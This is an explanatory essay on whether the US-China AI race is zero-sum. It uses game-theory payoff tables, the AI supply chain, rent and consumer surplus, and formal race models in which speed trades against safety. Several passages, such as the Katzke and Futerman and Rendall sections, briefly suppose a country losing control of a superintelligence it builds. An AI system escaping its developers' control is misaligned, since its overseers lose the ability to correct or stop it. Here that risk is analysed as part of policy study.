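# Is the AI Race Zero-Sum, and Who Captures the Economic Gains?

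## What do "zero-sum" and "capturing the gains" mean?

The "AI race" is the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians in Washington usually describe it as a contest that one country wins and the others lose. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, such a contest is called zero-sum. A separate dispute is about money. AI reaches users through a long chain of companies, from the makers of chip-making machines to the sellers of chatbots, and the companies that build the best models may not be the ones that profit most. To "capture the gains" is to keep a share of the benefit a technology creates, whether as profit, wages, tax or a useful service that costs its user less than it is worth.

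### Totals and shares

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains, the others lose. Suppose two companies split a market that stays at $100 million a year. If one raises its sales by $10 million, the other's sales fall by $10 million, and the two changes add up to zero.

Ordinary trade is positive-sum: it can leave the parties better off in total. Suppose a manufacturer builds a machine for $30 and sells it for $50 to a customer who values it at $80. The manufacturer gains $20 and the customer gains $30, for a total of $50. At a price of $70, the manufacturer would gain $40 and the customer $10. The total would still be $50, so bargaining over the price is zero-sum even though the sale is positive-sum.

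A negative-sum interaction leaves the parties worse off in total. Suppose two companies each spend $30 million lobbying for a license worth $40 million. The winner gains $10 million and the loser loses $30 million, so together they are $20 million poorer. Companies keep entering such contests because the winner still profits.

Governments often care about relative gains, meaning what their country gains compared with a rival. If the machine's maker and buyer are in two hostile countries and the price is $50, the buyer's country gains $10 more than the seller's. If each government counts only that difference, one records a gain of $10 and the other a loss of $10, so they treat the sale as zero-sum even though it made both countries richer. Whether AI is zero-sum therefore depends partly on what governments want.

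### Who calls it a race

The plainest official statements are American. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, says the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", and says the United States and its allies must win this race as America won the space race. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). But the government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, repeats the 2025 prediction almost word for word. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*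 (2026).

Politicians in both parties have expressed this idea. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer warning that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere: economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally".

Chinese officials reject the zero-sum frame, at least in public. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) quotes Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urging all parties to "abandon the zero-sum mentality". Lin was answering a question about a reported American plan to tell partner countries that they could not also join overlapping AI initiatives. A month earlier, President Xi Jinping had called for "openness and win-win" in a speech, according to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). *China warns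 US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, accepted the word "race" but wanted one "of catching up with one another" instead of a wrestling match with a winner and a loser.

Neither government consistently follows its own slogans. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, a position only one country can hold. China also has a practical reason to argue against exclusion, since American-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced technology out of its reach. Both sides are recruiting partners. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and India, and a new AI cooperation organization in Shanghai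 whose founding agreement 29 countries signed with China. The American administration wrote in the online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* that it is the uses of technology that create economic growth and new jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed total.

Some critics, including the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attack the race idea as a whole. The center's reply to the action plan, *Beyond the Space Race*, traces the idea to "winner-takes-all capitalism" and objects that it frames innovation as a zero-sum game. But a contest in which one competitor takes the whole prize need not be zero-sum, because the prize may be wealth that did not exist before.

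### Three different prizes

Much of the argument goes wrong because "winning" can mean military advantage, technical leadership or economic benefit, which work differently.

Military advantage comes closest to zero-sum. A weapon's value depends on what the opponent has, so one side's improvement directly reduces the other's security. Military competition can also be negative-sum. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger to each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. Arbel and Tokson add that a military race has no finish line, because a lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to disable the rival for good, by conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. They think politicians who mean this should say so.

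Technical leadership is a ranking, and a ranking is zero-sum because only one competitor can be first. But there is probably more than one ranking. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, the Stanford scholar and former Pentagon official Colin Kahl disputes the picture of "a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl separates the most advanced models from control of computing infrastructure, from influence over the technologies and standards that the world adopts, and from the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically carry over to another. By Kahl's figures, American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Yet for everyday work such as summarizing documents or writing routine code, Kahl found the difference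 between the two countries' best models already marginal. Kahl thinks each country will most likely lead in different parts of the field.

JPMorganChase's analysts reach a compatible result after comparing the two countries along seven dimensions. They judge the United States ahead overall, most clearly in hardware, and China ahead and gaining in energy. They also describe Washington as trying to win with the most capable models, and Beijing with cheap, good-enough models used everywhere. It is hard to say who is ahead if the two governments are trying to do different things.

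The AI race might still have a finish line if a system good enough to improve itself turned a small lead into one that rivals could never close. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies normally show diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks, and that a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They concede that this reply fails if self-improvement alone brings exponential growth. Nobody has settled whether it would, and much of the case for racing depends on the answer.

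Economic benefit looks least like a race. If AI helps a Chinese factory build cheaper machines and an American hospital buys them, both gain. The two economies already rely on each other's AI industries. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Richard Gray and Michael Gary note that the American company Airbnb uses a model from China's Alibaba for customer service, and that 286 Chinese companies have listed their shares on American exchanges. A lead still has value. JPMorganChase's analysts argue that a company's prospects increasingly depend on whether it builds on a winning AI platform, and that companies will do better or worse along with their countries. Their argument is about how the gains are divided, and the total could still grow.

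### The supply chain

No country makes AI alone. The AI supply chain has eight layers, and different firms lead in most of them.

| Layer | Main firms and their home countries |
|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Foundries, which manufacture chips to order | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) |
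| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States) |
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google (United States); Huawei (China) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States); Alibaba (China) |
| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (United States); DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) |
| Applications | Microsoft, Salesforce (United States); SAP (Germany); many smaller firms |
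| Users | Households, companies and governments everywhere |

Money moves up this table from the bottom. A user pays a monthly fee for an application, such as a program that drafts contracts. The application's maker pays an AI developer, a company that trains frontier models, each time the program sends a request to a model. Many developers also sell chatbots directly to the public. The developer spends much of its revenue renting computing power from a cloud company, which owns the data centers. The cloud company buys the processors for those data centers, mostly from Nvidia. Nvidia designs its processors but owns no factory for them, so it pays TSMC to manufacture them. It also buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. TSMC buys lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the world's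 only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns.

The number of rivals varies by layer. Thousands of firms write applications. According to CSIS, Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the global market for cloud infrastructure. Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Some companies also work in several layers. Google designs processors, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications, so one part of the company is often the customer of another.

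A firm can produce outside its home country. In early December 2026, President Trump broke ground on an expansion of TSMC's site in Arizona (White House, *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance*, 2026). Chips made there add to US gross domestic product (GDP), which measures production within a country's borders. The profit on them adds to the gross national income (GNI) of the countries where TSMC's shareholders live, because GNI measures what residents earn wherever the production takes place.

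### Revenue, profit and rent

Revenue, the money that customers pay, is a poor guide to who gains. Suppose an AI developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $40 million on computing to answer its customers' requests. That leaves a gross profit of $60 million, or a gross margin of 60 percent. The developer also spends $90 million on research, training new models, salaries and marketing, which results in an operating loss of $30 million, or an operating margin of minus 30 percent. Net profit is what remains for the owners after interest and taxes. With $5 million of interest to pay and no tax due, the developer has a net loss of $35 million despite its healthy gross margin.

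Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a supplier in business, and it usually comes from scarcity or a lack of rivals. Suppose a manufacturer must receive $50 for a memory chip to cover all its costs, including a normal return for its investors. If it can charge $80 because buyers have no alternative, $30 of that is rent. A company whose profit only gives investors that normal return earns no rent, even if the profit is large.

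These terms explain how a technology can do a great deal of good while its maker earns little. Suppose an AI translation is worth $20 to the person who needs it and costs $2 in computing to produce. A developer without rivals could charge almost $20. If a second developer offers an equally good translation, the two undercut each other until the price approaches $2, and neither recovers what it spent on training its model. The user now keeps about $18. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what users would have paid and what they did pay. If processors then run short, their seller can raise the cost of computing to $6. Both developers have to charge $6 and still earn nothing, the user's surplus shrinks to $14, and $4 goes to the processor seller as rent. In each case the translation is worth $18 more than the resources it uses, but a developer keeps much of that only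 if it has no rivals.

Arbel and Tokson suspect that real AI models are moving toward the case with two equal developers. On the view they report, users increasingly switch between models based on cost and convenience, and rivals copy quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with a comparable model four months later. They contrast this with the most advanced lithography, where a lead has lasted for decades because it rests on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that competitors can't learn from a published paper. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides, and that developers may still distinguish themselves by price, speed or capability. But if they are right that a lead in AI is harder to keep than one in lithography, the profits from AI may go to businesses far removed from the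 companies with the top-ranked models.

Whether the AI race is zero-sum and who captures the gains are separate questions. The first is whether the total gain from AI is fixed, so that one country's gain must be another's loss, or whether it grows or shrinks depending on what countries do. The second is how the gains are divided among the firms in the AI supply chain, their users and the countries where they live.

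## Is the contest between countries zero-sum?

Game theorists analyze a contest between two countries by listing the choices open to each and what each would receive from every combination. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook guide for students of world politics, calls this outcome stable because each side is already playing its best response to the other.

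In the simplest model of the AI race, each country can cooperate or race. Cooperating might mean trading, sharing research on accidents and observing agreed limits on weapons. Racing means treating a lead over the rival as more important than any of these. Depending on the payoffs, the result can be a zero-sum game, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the advice about whether to negotiate differs for each.

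### Three games

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an explainer on international relations, uses dividing a dollar as an example of a strictly zero-sum game. If the contest over AI were strictly zero-sum, an agreement to stop racing could never make both countries better off.

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, and they serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In the AI version, each country does better by racing whether or not its rival races, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Such a race is not zero-sum, because both countries could gain from an agreement not to race. But each would also gain by breaking the agreement, so it needs either inspections and penalties or the prospect that a country that cheats will lose future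 deals.

The stag hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others should stay for the stag, and one who expects them to wander off should chase a rabbit. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where nobody does. No hunter gains by deserting companions who stay, so an agreement mainly has to reassure each hunter that the others will stay.

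### One set of payoffs, all three games

Suppose the numbers below measure everything that two countries, A and B, materially get from AI. A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each government cares only about its own payoff, this is a stag hunt. When B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by racing. When B races, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by racing.

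Now suppose that each government also dislikes its rival's gains. Its utility, or satisfaction with the outcome, is its own payoff minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) is the rivalry coefficient. A government with a ψ of 0.5 would give up half a billion dollars to deny its rival a billion. The next table shows each country's utility at four values of ψ.

| What the countries do | ψ = 0 | ψ = 0.2 | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 1 |
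|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B cooperates | 3, 1 | 2.8, 0.4 | 2.5, −0.5 | 2, −2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Resulting game | Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Zero-sum |

When B cooperates, A gets 4 − 4ψ from cooperating and 3 − ψ from racing, so cooperating is better only if ψ is below 1/3. Racing against a cooperative rival lowers A's payoff by one unit and B's by three, which is worthwhile for A if it values each unit of B's loss at more than a third of a unit of its own payoff. When B races, A gets 1 − 3ψ from cooperating and 2 − 2ψ from racing, so racing is better for any ψ of zero or more.

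When ψ is between 1/3 and 1, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual racing, because 4 − 4ψ is more than 2 − 2ψ, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At ψ = 1, their utilities add up to zero in every outcome. This is true for any material payoffs, because the two utilities add up to (1 − ψ) times the material total. Mutual cooperation still produces eight units of material benefit and mutual racing only four, but each government's utility is zero in both cases.

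Rivalry makes cooperation harder to justify even while the game remains a stag hunt. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A should cooperate only if *p* is greater than (1 + ψ) / (2 − 2ψ). This threshold is 50 percent with no rivalry (ψ = 0) and 75 percent at ψ = 0.2. At ψ = 1/3, cooperating is not strictly better for A even if A is certain that B will cooperate.

So what governments want can alone make a contest zero-sum. The example doesn't show that the real contest works this way, and the thresholds depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. For example, if a country that raced alone received 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even with no rivalry.

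Governments' trade decisions give some clues about ψ. Selling the $50 machine from the earlier example abroad gives the seller's country $20 and the buyer's $30, so the seller's government should allow the sale if its ψ is below two-thirds. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China subject to a 25 percent fee. On the $50 machine, that fee would be $12.50. If the buyer paid it on top of the price, the seller's country would gain $32.50 and the buyer's $17.50. With a ψ of 1, the seller's government would approve the sale but the buyer's would refuse it. Two such governments could agree only to an exactly equal split, and even then they would be indifferent to trading. The United States and China trade a great deal, which suggests that at least one of their governments, and probably both, has a ψ well below 1 for most goods.

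### Why count a rival's gain as a loss?

Political scientists argued about this long before the AI race. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help countries cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco replied that this view misunderstands how the lack of a world government affects countries' willingness to cooperate. Realists think a country has to worry that its partner will gain more from a deal, because the partner may later use that advantage against it. A country might therefore reject a deal that would make it richer.

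Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to explaining the disagreement by different assumptions about what countries want. In Powell's model, countries care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, above all whether they can profitably use force. A short summary of the debate in E-International Relations concludes that cooperation has poor prospects if countries would lose little by fighting, and becomes feasible if they would lose enough to be deterred. On this view, ψ reflects these constraints rather than a fixed taste for winning. It should be high for a technology that could help a rival win a war and low for software that schedules hospital appointments, and anything that makes war less attractive should reduce it.

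*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two countries but matters much less with more than two. Suppose a deal would give the United States 3 and China 4. If the American government cares only about its gain relative to China's, it counts the deal as a loss of 1 and refuses. Now add India, which gets nothing from the deal. If the American government compares its gain with the average of its two rivals' gains, which is 2, it comes out 1 ahead and accepts. A country that refuses to trade with anyone who might gain slightly more is likely to fall behind the others.

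Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the game without them is not a prisoner's dilemma. The worked example shows a weaker form of this effect, since a ψ of only 0.34 turns its stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that starts in a prisoner's dilemma races even when ψ is zero.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal had allowed for one important exception: relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few countries matter most. That exception fits the most advanced AI fairly well, since the United States and China are far ahead of most other countries, but it is a poor fit for the market for AI applications or for the supply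 chain, where Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are indispensable.

There is some evidence that American officials care a great deal about relative position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a news column that reported, from private conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, that every move was calculated "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". It also presents the opposing view that the strong version of the race story is promoted almost entirely by Westerners, and that the race to build human-level AI is really among mostly American companies. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) blames the concern with relative position on the habit of asking which country is number one. A government that makes being number one its goal has in effect set ψ to 1, whatever the technology does for its citizens.

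### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the same coefficient to AI in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, and describe the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma whenever ψ is above zero. They assume that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses for safety therefore falls behind, so both cut alignment to the minimum.

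That may well happen, but ψ does little to explain it. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, a country's own slowdown doesn't change its rival's capability, so racing raises the country's score by the same amount whether ψ is 0 or 1. The countries race because their scores rise with capability and don't include safety. The dilemma appears only when Catalini and colleagues compare the result with a level of alignment that would be best for the world. Their ψ is also narrower than the one in the worked example, because it applies only to a rival's capability, not to everything the rival gains. An American government could worry intensely about China's military AI and not mind if Chinese patients got better medicine.

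In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), the University of Hong Kong philosophers Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue that a stag hunt is a better comparison than a race. They define a race as a contest for something that only one side can enjoy but that neither can easily keep from the other. They argue that AI models are close to the opposite. OpenAI was able to cut off its Chinese users, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models without leaving fewer for others. The prize for cooperating, the "stag", is partly the commercial benefit of developing AI together and partly avoiding shared mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because one government overestimates the threat from the other.

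They contrast this with the car scene in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose rival keeps going does best to swerve, but in a stag hunt a country whose rival races does best to race too, which is why suspicion is so harmful. If both governments tell their citizens that they are in a race they must win, each gives the other a reason to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar pattern in regulation, where every major power says it supports "responsible AI" but they struggle to coordinate as each tries to take the lead.

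The stag-hunt argument is most convincing for software that people can copy freely. It is weaker for chips, since a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to another, and weakest for military power. Even when a technology is easy to share, countries may not be in a stag hunt. China could benefit from open American research and still do best by keeping its own discoveries secret, which would make openness a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong's case for cooperation also includes an argument about relative gains. They defend chip sales to China partly on the grounds that global dependence on American technology gives the United States leverage.

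### The military case for zero-sum

The best argument that the race is zero-sum concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the first country to build it gained a decisive military advantage, it could disarm its rivals or threaten to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

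This argument holds even if governments aren't spiteful. A country at its rival's mercy can't be sure of keeping its territory or its independence, so its economic gains aren't secure either. The winner could dictate how to divide everything that trade and technology had produced. Powell's point about force also supports the realists here, because if AI let countries conquer or coerce others with little loss to themselves, they would have good reason to care about relative gains in almost everything.

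*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter, *W*, to represent how much the winner takes. A country that wins safely receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the prize is fixed and one country gets all of it. If *W* is 0, the loser does as well as the winner. *W* describes what the technology and its owner leave for the other side, whereas ψ describes what governments care about. In the model, two self-interested countries would both pause under a wider range of conditions when *W* is smaller.

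Is *W* close to 1? Katzke and Futerman, who set out the military argument to criticize it, think a decisive advantage requires two conditions. The jump in military capability has to be sudden, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one or interfere before it was complete. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not impose its will on a rival that could still destroy American cities. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument and don't try to show that they will hold.

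If they do hold, Katzke and Futerman argue, the race becomes far worse than zero-sum. A nuclear power that expected its deterrent to fail soon might attack data centers and chip factories first, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The winner might lose control of its own system. Even a fully controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so most people in the winning country might gain little.

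Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. Their printed table appears to reverse the remaining payoffs, but their explanation requires 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for its rival. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of also holding back. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain mutual restraint.

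That result depends on valuing racing alone at 10. A government that expected to win quickly, before anyone could attack, and to control what it built would value racing alone much more highly, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government that fears losing control might race, as Katzke and Futerman illustrate. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. They will choose to build it. If inspections or an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, they would choose not to, even with the same preferences.

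### Different parts of the race are different games

Even weapons are not purely zero-sum, because arms cost money and can provoke wars. Two countries that arm equally end up with the same balance of power as before and less to spend on everything else, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Arms control could help, but it is rare. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the main obstacle is that inspections open enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the country being inspected. For AI in general, Katzke and Futerman expect arms control to fail, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, which they expect to require exceptionally large and recognizable data centers. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such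 control harder.

Market share is zero-sum because shares have to add up to 100 percent, but total sales can grow. If Chinese companies doubled their share of a market from 10 to 20 percent while it grew from $100 billion to $300 billion, everyone else's sales would still rise from $90 billion to $240 billion. A larger share may or may not bring a country lasting profit.

Productivity fits none of the three games well. A country that uses AI to run its hospitals or factories better gains whether or not its rival does the same, so it doesn't need to trust the rival or sign a treaty. Rivalry doesn't change the decision either, unless one country's improvement directly harms the other. Rivalry matters more for trade that makes both countries more productive, because a government with a high ψ may block a sale that would benefit its own companies. Blocking the sale makes most sense when the rival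 can turn the extra wealth into weapons.

Science gives countries reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Anyone can use a published result without using it up, and a cure discovered in Shanghai works in Chicago. Yet each country may be tempted to read its rival's papers and keep its own best work secret. The temptation is greatest when a discovery has military or commercial value, and research then looks like a prisoner's dilemma. When a problem needs data or effort from both countries, research is closer to a stag hunt.

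The stag hunt fits accident prevention best. A country's own caution does little to protect it if a rival's system causes a disaster that crosses borders, and neither country benefits from causing one. The stag hunt may not fit if rushing also brings a large enough advantage.

Even when countries would all gain from an agreement, they can disagree over its terms. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two stages, in which countries first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. A treaty on AI accidents could make two countries safer, but each would prefer a version that opened more of the other's laboratories to inspection and fewer of its own.

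## What do models of the race predict when speed adds danger?

A race becomes negative-sum when going faster can destroy the prize. Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth $100 billion and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect $50 billion on average. If both skip safety tests to save time, neither gets ahead of the other, but they create a 20 percent chance of an accident that leaves nothing to win. Each can then expect only $40 billion.

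Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, could trigger a war, or could lose control of what it builds. A country that is overtaken loses roughly what its rival gains, but if there is a war or a loss of control, both countries could lose more than either hoped to win. Most formal models of the race focus on loss of control and similar accidents.

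### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI, and the model has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
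3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by taking more risks.

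Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams, and with µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, their chances of winning would still be even, but each team's expected payoff would be 0.5.

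If every team's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so it can expect about *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the risk is 40 percent.

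If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble and the strong ones are more careful. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
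| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but reduces it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. The model's percentages mean little because they depend on arbitrary units for capability and safety.

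### Knowing who is ahead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its parameter *m*, called decisiveness, measures how reliably the country with the higher score wins. A country with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 percent if *m* is 50. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

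The case for secrecy also depends on luck. Publishing capabilities may reveal a wide gap, which leads the countries to compete less, or a narrow one, which leads both to cut safety to win. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. So a government can't assume that openness about AI capabilities will make a race safer. It would need to know how much success in AI research still depends on luck, and nobody has measured that.

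The paper illustrates the model with Cold War history. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This example shows how secrecy can intensify a race, but it is weak evidence about safety because it is mostly about how many missiles each side built.

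A bigger lead may not make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when countries use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind waits until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in this model a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. Extending America's lead could therefore backfire if China came to see losing as intolerable.

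### How likely must disaster be?

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster could be human extinction. Suppose instead that winning is worth 1 to a country, losing 0, and a disaster −*C*. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5.

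Now suppose that a country racing alone would win 80 percent of the time, but that its AI would cause a disaster with probability *d*. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × [(1 − *d*) − *dC*], which is less than 0.5 if *d* is greater than 0.375 / (1 + *C*).

If its rival is already racing, the country has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − *d*) − *dC* if it races too. If it holds back, it wins 20 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.2 − 0.8*dC*. Racing is worse than holding back only if *d* is greater than 3 / (5 + 2*C*).

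| How much worse disaster is than losing (*C*) | Racing is worse if the rival holds back and *d* is above | Racing is worse if the rival races and *d* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No worse (0) | 37.5% | 60% |
| By the value of winning (1) | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| By four times the value of winning (4) | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| By nine times the value of winning (9) | 3.8% | 13.0% |

At any risk above zero, two countries are worse off if both race than if both hold back, because racing together adds danger without changing either country's odds of winning. The thresholds determine when a country would hold back out of self-interest. If *C* is 4 and the risk is 5 percent, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 percent they are in a stag hunt, and each does better by holding back if it is confident enough that the other will. At 30 percent each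 does better by holding back even if the other races.

A more valuable prize justifies more risk. If winning were worth twice as much and disaster were no worse, the 7.5 percent threshold would rise to 12.5 percent. But the danger may grow with the prize. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, which would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling superintelligence.

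Roussel and colleagues make a similar calculation, but in their model the benefit of racing depends on how much safety a country skips and how uncertain the technology is. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least 1.6, but that pausing while the rival races makes sense only if *C* is at least 8.9.

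The two countries may choose differently if one is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused or both raced. The same formulas imply that the leader should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above 1.4, while the country behind should race against a paused leader unless *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the country behind races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". This is a problem for proposals that the United States pause first, because a rival that is behind would keep racing.

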